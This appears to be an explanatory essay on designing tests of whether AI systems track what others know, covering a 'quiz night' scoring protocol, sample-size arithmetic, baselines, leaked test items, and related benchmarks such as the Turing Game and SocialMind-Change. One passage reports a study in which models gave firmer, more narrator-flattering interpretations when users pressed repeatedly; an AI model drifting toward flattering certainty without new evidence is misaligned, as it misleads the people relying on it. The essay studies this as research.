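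In one conversation, Paul has texted Ines's new number to say that the hall's front door is jammed. She says that she is heading to the hall, and the witness replies, "great, see you there". In the other, Paul has sent the text to her old number, and the witness replies, "use the side door, front one's jammed". Both replies are appropriate. If the witness had swapped them, Ines would have received the same news twice in the first case and gone to the jammed door in the second.

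### The scoring rule

The researchers publish the rule before the first conversation, so that they can't adjust it to the results:

1. Collect everything the witness writes to Ines after Paul's message.
2. Show those words, and nothing else, to two coders. Each answers one question: does the witness warn Ines about the door? Asking "did you see Paul's text about the door?" counts as a warning.
3. If the coders disagree, a third one decides.
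4. The reply is appropriate if the witness warns Ines when she doesn't have the message, or doesn't warn her when she does.
5. Silence or nonsense is inappropriate in every version.

Gong and colleagues propose scoring live conversations turn by turn, with weights that add up to one. In this test, only the turns after Paul's message have any weight, because earlier turns give no evidence about what the witness thinks Ines knows.

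If the four versions are equally common, a witness that always warns Ines scores 50%, and so does one that never does.

### How many conversations?

Suppose the researchers want to know whether a system does as well as people, and expect appropriate replies from people 80% of the time and from the system 60% of the time. By convention, they accept a 5% risk of finding a difference that doesn't exist and a 20% risk of missing one that does. The second figure means that the study has 80% power. Gan (2025), in *Impact of Sample Size and Its Estimation in Medical Research*, gives the formula for comparing two proportions:

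n = (z₁₋α/₂ + z₁₋β)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here n is the number of conversations in each condition, and p₁ and p₂ are the expected proportions. The two z values come from the normal distribution and are 1.960 for the 5% risk and 0.842 for 80% power. So

n = (1.960 + 0.842)² × (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.4) / (0.8 − 0.6)² = 7.85 × 0.40 / 0.04 = 78.5

That means 79 conversations with people and 79 with the system. A slightly different formula in *Statistical primer* gives 82. If one conversation in ten breaks down, the researchers need to start 88 in each condition to finish with 79.

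It takes many more conversations to find out whether the witness relies on particular words. A witness that reads "texted Ines" as "Ines knows" will do well in three versions and badly in the one where Paul texts the old number. Statisticians call this an interaction, because the effect of Ines's knowledge on the score depends on the wording. To measure it, the researchers take the gap between the two columns of the table for wording B and subtract the gap for wording A. If D is the result, the number of conversations needed for each version is

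n = 7.85 × [the sum of p(1 − p) over the four versions] / D²

The next table assumes that the witness replies appropriately 80% of the time in the other three versions.

| Appropriate replies in the old-number version | D | Conversations per version | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 60 points | 14 | 56 |
| 60% | 20 points | 142 | 568 |
| 70% | 10 points | 542 | 2,168 |

A witness that nearly always falls for the phrase is easy to catch. The formula is unreliable for samples as small as 14, and Gan's rule of thumb, at least five expected cases of each outcome, would raise that figure to 25. A witness that falls for it only occasionally is very hard to catch. *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023), a post on a statistics blog, explains why this is generally so. An interaction has twice the standard error of a main effect, and if it is also half the size, it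 needs a sample 4² = 16 times as large. Here the ratio is about 14 (2,168 against 158), because proportions near 80% vary less than those near 60%.

Running 2,168 conversations is practical with language models but not with people. At ten minutes each, the 79 conversations with people take about 13 hours, and testing for a 20-point interaction in people would take about 95 hours.

To find out whether the wording matters, researchers have to test D itself. If they test the effect of Ines's knowledge separately for each wording, it can be significant for A and not for B even when the two effects are almost equal, because one result just reaches significance and the other falls just short. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, calls it bad reasoning to conclude from such a split that the wording matters, and lists this mistake among the reasons why so many small studies seem to find interactions.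 *Guidance for protocol content and reporting of factorial randomised trials*, written for medical trials, recommends stating in advance which groups the main comparisons involve and whether the sample size assumes an interaction.

Running the door story 568 times would mostly show how the system handles that story, so the researchers need many stories with the same structure. The simple formulas then no longer apply exactly, because conversations about the same story tend to resemble each other. Gan recommends simulation in such cases. The researchers generate data with the effect they expect, run their planned analysis on it, and repeat this at least a thousand times. The share of runs that find the effect is the study's power.

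### What to compare the score with

A one-line program could warn Ines whenever Paul's message contains the word "doesn't" and otherwise say nothing about the door. It would reply appropriately in three of the four versions, scoring 75%, so a system that scored 80% overall might be hardly better than a keyword search. The program always fails the old-number version, so the researchers should report scores on that version separately and require a good score there to pass.

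The researchers should also run the system on conversations without the last sentence of Paul's message. Nothing in these conversations indicates what Ines knows, so the system should score about 50% whatever its habits. If it scores well above that, the conversations contain some other clue to the answer, such as a difference in how the researcher playing Ines types.

Researchers can check whether the scoring rule is fair by scoring people as witnesses. Some people will warn Ines even when she has been sent a text with the information, because she may not have read it. If half of the human witnesses do this, the rule for that version is too strict. The researchers should check for this in a pilot study before they test any machine.

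Finally, they can ask the witness a belief question: "Before you last wrote to her, did Ines know about the door?" With a language model, they can copy the conversation, stop the copy just before the reply and ask there, so the question can't influence the reply and the reply can't influence the answer. With people, they have to ask afterwards. If a witness says Ines didn't know but let her walk to the front door, it failed to use what it knew. EnactToM and DialToM were built to find this gap. A witness that warned her but says she already knew may just warn everybody.

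### Leaked items and coaching prompts

Once the researchers publish the door story, later models may train on it. Changing the names and replacing the door with a lift would help only a little, because a model could still learn to answer "tell her" whenever a story mentions an "old number". The researchers need new ways for a character to miss a message in each round of testing, and should keep them private until they have used them.

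Writing new items now takes less work. *SOTOPIA-TOM* (YS, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.2 to draft workplace scenarios from good and bad examples and, with more reasoning, to correct the drafts. People then reviewed them, which produced 160 scenarios, and the researchers made another 600 without human review. The set-up resembles Paul's message because three to five agents can write to everyone or to one colleague, and each has to tell the right colleague the right facts and keep secrets from the others. GPT-5 did best, with 62% on a combined score.

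In the same study, a prompt based on tracking the other agents' beliefs raised GPT-4o's combined score from 15% to 40% and cut its rate of serious privacy violations from 9.9% to 2.7%. Such a prompt is useful to anyone who wants a discreet assistant, but in the quiz night protocol, an instruction to consider what your partner knows would remove the need to think of it unprompted. The researchers can also run a version with that instruction, as long as they report it separately.

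*Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect in a game where two copies of a model must pick the same word without communicating. Each copy gets a profession and the same four words. Suppose one is a chef, the other is a gardener, and the words are "oven", "spade", "herb" and "house". If each knows the other's job, both should pick "herb", which suits both jobs. If only the chef knows the other's job, and both know this, they should pick "spade", because the gardener has no reason to think of cooking. If neither knows, they should pick "house".

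Gemini 3.1 Pro did this almost perfectly when at least one player knew the other's job. When neither knew, it struggled unless the prompt told it to reflect on the other player's identity and knowledge. Most of the 14 models succeeded in 10% to 30% of these games with that prompt and almost always failed without it. Rocca and colleagues point out that a model can pick "herb" by association alone, so success when both players know each other's jobs is weak evidence of theory of mind. Each model played ten games for each combination of knowledge and prompt, far too few to tell an 80% success rate from a 60% one.

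### Style and ambiguity

Judges in San Diego and Finland often decided by style. Coders in the quiz night protocol have less chance to do so, since they see a few words and answer a yes-or-no question about them. With thousands of replies, researchers will probably use a language model as a coder and check a sample by hand. YS and colleagues had two people check their AI judge's decisions on 30 transcripts. The two checkers agreed with each other 95.8% of the time, and the AI judge was right 94.7% of the time.

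Even this error rate raises the required sample size. If a coder misclassifies 5% of replies in either direction, a true 80% looks like 77% and a true 60% looks like 59%. The gap shrinks from 20 points to 18, and the number of conversations needed per condition rises from 79 to 102.

Better coding can't fix an item that has no right answer. *Reading Too Much Into It?* (Fong, Jiang and colleagues, October 2026) presented MentalLoom, a set of 604 short accounts in which somebody's behaviour towards the narrator has both a plausible friendly explanation and a plausible unfriendly one. The researchers gave the accounts to eight language models, then asked three more times for an explanation, as a worried user might, without adding any facts about the event. In some versions the narrator also mentioned symptoms of depression or social anxiety.

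Over the conversation, the models' interpretations became more certain and more favorable to the narrator. Fong and colleagues scored each interpretation of the other person's attitude to the narrator as −1 (negative), 0 or 1 (positive), multiplied the score by 1/3, 2/3 or 1 according to how confidently the model stated it, and averaged the results. "She may be annoyed with you" scores −1/3, and "she definitely likes you" scores 1. Between the first reply and the last, the average rose from 3.8% to 17.7% for narrators who mentioned no symptoms, and from 5.2% to 23.4% for those with social anxiety. The models were also more certain after the conversation than when the researchers gave them the final request directly. The researchers suggest that models may treat repeated questions as a sign of dissatisfaction with an uncertain answer.

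If a witness in a Turing test gives a firmer answer after the judge presses it about what somebody thinks, that may show only that the witness noticed the pressure. A witness that tracks the evidence should stay unsure until the judge supplies more of it.

Knowing when one can't tell what somebody knows is part of mentalising, so researchers have a reason to keep ambiguous items in the test. The quiz night protocol could include a fifth version in which Paul writes, "Tried texting Ines, no idea if it went through." It is then unclear whether Ines knows about the jammed door, but warning her is still sensible, because a short message costs a few pence and could save her a walk round the building. The scoring rule can therefore require a warning, and "I can't tell" as the answer to the belief question.

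### Two humans looking for each other

Lewandowski and colleagues describe a modified Turing test, the Turing Game, in *ToM4AI 2025* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2025), a volume of workshop papers. Two humans and a machine chat in one group, with no separate judge. When ready, each human votes for the player they think is the machine. The humans win only if both are right, so each must identify the machine and also convince the other human that they aren't it.

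Two humans who guessed at random would both be right a quarter of the time. Humans won 76% of the games that had a winner, but they gave up in about a quarter of all games and won 48% of the total. Their accuracy rose with time and levelled off after about three minutes. The researchers also rank players and give more weight to the strongest players' games, which cut one bot's win rate from 24.7% to 11.7%. This weighting deals well with careless judges, and the quiz night protocol could rank its coders the same way.

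Lewandowski and colleagues say that the game involves theory of mind because players anticipate what others will do. This is clearest for the two humans, who need each other's trust. The machine has to blend in, which it may do by style alone. Everyone in the group chat sees the same messages, so a player can't tell one of the others something in private and see who acts on it.

### A machine that joins a community

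Pantsar (2025), in *Intelligence is not deception*, objects that the Turing test rewards machines for pretending to be people. He proposes a community-based intelligence test. An AI system joins an online community, such as a group of mathematicians, as any new member would, and takes part for perhaps a couple of years. The researchers question the members only at the end, to find out whether they recognised it as a machine, and the system passes if they didn't.

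The members don't know that they are judges, so they don't go looking for a machine, and the developers don't train the system to pass as human. If someone asks whether it is a computer, it will say yes, but Pantsar argues that it has already failed because the question shows suspicion. The researchers still have to hide its identity behind a name and an email address. Pantsar distinguishes this concealment from designing a machine's answers to deceive, but the members would be misled either way, and they can't consent to a test they don't know about. He says that researchers must settle such ethical questions first, and that there are no plans to run the test.

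Two years of mathematical correspondence would offer many opportunities to mentalise. For example, a member who explains a lemma to a newcomer but not to its author is adapting to what each of them knows. But nobody would vary the readers' knowledge systematically, and a system that wrote excellent proofs might be accepted even if it understood its readers poorly. Pantsar designed the test for intelligence in a particular field, so these are weaknesses only when it is used to test theory of mind.

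In a distantly related experiment, reported in *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), people judged whether Reddit discussions were real or written by language models, and they mistook the artificial ones for real 39% of the time. They read finished discussions, so no machine had to respond to a live participant.

### Choosing what to say in a group

Liang and Nakamura (2026), in *Understanding Mental States to Guide Social Influence in Multi-Person Group Dialogue*, built SocialMind-Change, a benchmark with 1,200 stories. Each story follows four characters through five scenes, and the model plays one character who tries to change how another feels or acts without upsetting the rest. Every scored question is multiple choice, although Liang and Nakamura describe the model as generating dialogue. The model picks the best next remark, predicts or explains its effects, or picks a plan for all five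 scenes.

People answered 76.6% of the questions correctly, while GPT-4o, the best of the nine models, answered 48.9% correctly. These models are old, so we can infer little about current ones from their scores. GPT-4o was good at picking the next remark and sometimes did better than people, but it got only 33% to 41% of the questions about later effects right. In 14% to 22% of cases, it correctly predicted a change in somebody's state of mind after failing easier questions that the prediction depended on. Liang and Nakamura call these apparent-success errors and suspect that shallow patterns cause them. Such errors are a good reason to ask the belief question about Ines.

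The table compares the four designs on the seven patterns that would be evidence of mentalising. "By chance" means the pattern can appear only if somebody happens to create the occasion for it.

| Pattern | Quiz night protocol | Turing Game | Community-based test | SocialMind-Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply changes when only somebody's knowledge changes | Yes | No | By chance | No |
| Reply stays the same when only the wording changes | Yes | No | No | No |
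| Witness keeps its own knowledge separate | Yes | By chance | By chance | Partly |
| Beliefs combine with aims | No | By chance | By chance | Yes |
| Witness acts without a prompt | Yes | By chance | Yes | No |
| Witness notices that it was wrong | No | By chance | By chance | No |
| Witness applies a new rule about who can know what | No | By chance | By chance | No |

Almost anything can come up in the free conversations, but little is certain to, while the controlled designs test only a few patterns. A small change to the Turing Game would combine some of the advantages of both. If each human could send a few private messages, one could tell a story to only one of the other two players, then watch the group chat to see whether a player mentions it to someone who hasn't heard it.
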